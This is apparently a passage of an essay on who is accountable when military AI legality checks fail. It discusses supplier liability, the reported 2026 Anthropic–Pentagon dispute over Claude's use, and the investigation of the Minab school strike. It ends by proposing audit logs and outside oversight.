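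Suppliers who know what their customers are doing can be criminally liable. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg convicted Bruno Tesch, who owned a firm that supplied Zyklon B gas to Auschwitz, and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher. It acquitted Joachim Drosihn, a technician at the firm. The court's legal adviser had said that even if Drosihn knew how the SS used the gas, he was not guilty unless he could influence the supply. The same reasoning would protect a junior programmer who had no say over a sale. An executive could be criminally liable for continuing to supply a check after learning that the customer had removed the rules in order to approve massacres, but the developer in the warehouse case would not be.

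Under the Hague Convention of 1907, a state that fights a war is responsible for all acts of its armed forces, even if nobody proves which officer was guilty, and it must pay compensation where the case demands it. But individuals can rarely enforce this duty, and governments often prefer to pay without admitting fault. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Flight 655 without accepting legal liability.

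Compensation can create moral hazard too. If the money comes from the national treasury, the headquarters that deleted the rule loses nothing and has little reason to restore it. A government could pay the families at once, then charge part of the cost to that headquarters' budget after an independent inquiry.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic disagreed about who sets the limits on a military system. Anthropic's terms barred using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a risk to the military's supply chain. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within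 hours. Anthropic later sued.

Each side had a reasonable argument. An elected government shouldn't have to ask a private company which lawful operations it may carry out. But "lawful" is a weak limit if the customer's own lawyers define it in secret opinions, as they did for the boat strikes. The dispute showed that a supplier can refuse to sell on the customer's terms, but that it may suffer serious harm for refusing and a competitor may take its place.

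It also showed how little such limits affect individual strikes. The bombing of Iran began on 28 February, the day after the break. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude worked with Maven, the military's targeting and intelligence platform, to identify points of interest, but did not directly create targets. A ban on fully autonomous weapons doesn't cover that kind of work if a human approves each strike.

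Whoever controls part of a legality check should be responsible for that part. A headquarters that insists on choosing the rules can't blame the developer for a rule it removed, and a developer that keeps the power to change the software remotely should answer for its updates. The contract could require each side to notify the other in writing, with a copy to an outside auditor, before changing a rule. With those records, investigators in the warehouse case would find the April decision on the first day.

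### The Minab school

On 28 February 2026 a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) says the school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard facility, and cites an analysis by the investigative group Bellingcat that identified an American Tomahawk. DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) gives the local prosecutor's count of 156 dead, including 120 pupils, while Iranian state media reported 182.

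Early reports suggested that old data led to the strike. The Washington Post (2026) reported in March that the initial investigation appeared to show the US military had hit the school, probably because of an intelligence error on the target list. Senator Kaine (2026), a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth that an analyst had reportedly questioned the target as early as 2019, but that the military kept revalidating it.

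Kaine asks why that warning was ignored, but The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the analyst recorded it in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. If so, the people who revalidated the target may never have known about it. The fault would then lie mainly with those who left the two systems unconnected. The same would be true in Ortiz's headquarters if patrol reports never reached the check.

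Commanders had other warnings. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed alerts in critical databases warning that information about potential targets was badly out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", to supply targets quickly at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

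Those alerts are the closest real counterpart to a flag in these cases, though they concerned the age of the data, not the law. If the reports are right, the software gave a correct warning and senior people overrode it. In the warehouse case, by contrast, the check missed a breach. An alert that reads only "old information" is easy to dismiss when hundreds of targets carry the same one, but the commanders still knew they were relying on old information.

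AI's part is much less certain. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped US and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The New York Times reported that investigators had examined whether AI was to blame for the mistake. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, which is hard to reconcile with the Times's statement that Claude did not directly create the targets. According to DeCamp, citing Bloomberg, the Pentagon's unpublished report found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI all contributed.

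AI helped to run the campaign in which the school was hit, and the military's inquiry reportedly criticises how much people relied on AI. Nobody has publicly shown that an AI selected the school or that people working without one would have noticed the error. The wrong classification was already years old when the school was hit. None of these accounts mentions a legality check.

No one has publicly been held accountable for the strike either. Cohen reports that the first two stages of damage assessment had pointed to US responsibility within a week. An officer from outside Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, led the investigation and gave the command his findings in April. In May the command's chief told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).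 In July the Associated Press (2026) noted that the administration had not directly accepted blame. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had not released the findings, and by then no disciplinary action had become public.

A US official told Cohen that the delay was necessary because the failures went back years and involved several layers of mistakes. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why commanders still bombing Iran could not see the lessons. Cohen's sources said Central Command let only a handful of officers read the investigators' findings. They also said that leaders had not ordered the usual in-depth review by the Defense Intelligence Agency, partly because an earlier one had embarrassed the president. Hegseth's department later dismissed the agency's director.

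Amnesty International (2026) called for a war-crime investigation into whether US forces had acted recklessly. DeCamp reports that Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth, which links the strike to Hegseth's cuts in civilian protection. ProPublica reports that in the year before the war, the Pentagon dissolved a programme for reducing civilian harm. The closure may have removed people who would have questioned the target, but no published finding shows that it caused the strike.

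Minab doesn't fit Sparrow's argument or Elish's very well. Every reported failure traces back to human decisions, so there is no need to suppose that an unpredictable machine left a gap in responsibility. The nearest operator has not publicly taken the blame either. The command that carried out the campaign has held the findings, and its parent department decides when to publish them. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards".

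An army can prepare for this before it switches on a legality check. It should name the people responsible for the age of each map, each deleted rule and each bypassed alert, and record when they hand the job to someone else. The outside body that holds a copy of the log should have the legal power to publish an unclassified account within, say, 120 days of a credible report of civilian deaths. The army could rehearse this with the warehouse case. The system still isn't ready for use if investigators can identify Ortiz in ten minutes but need a month to find out who deleted the April rule.
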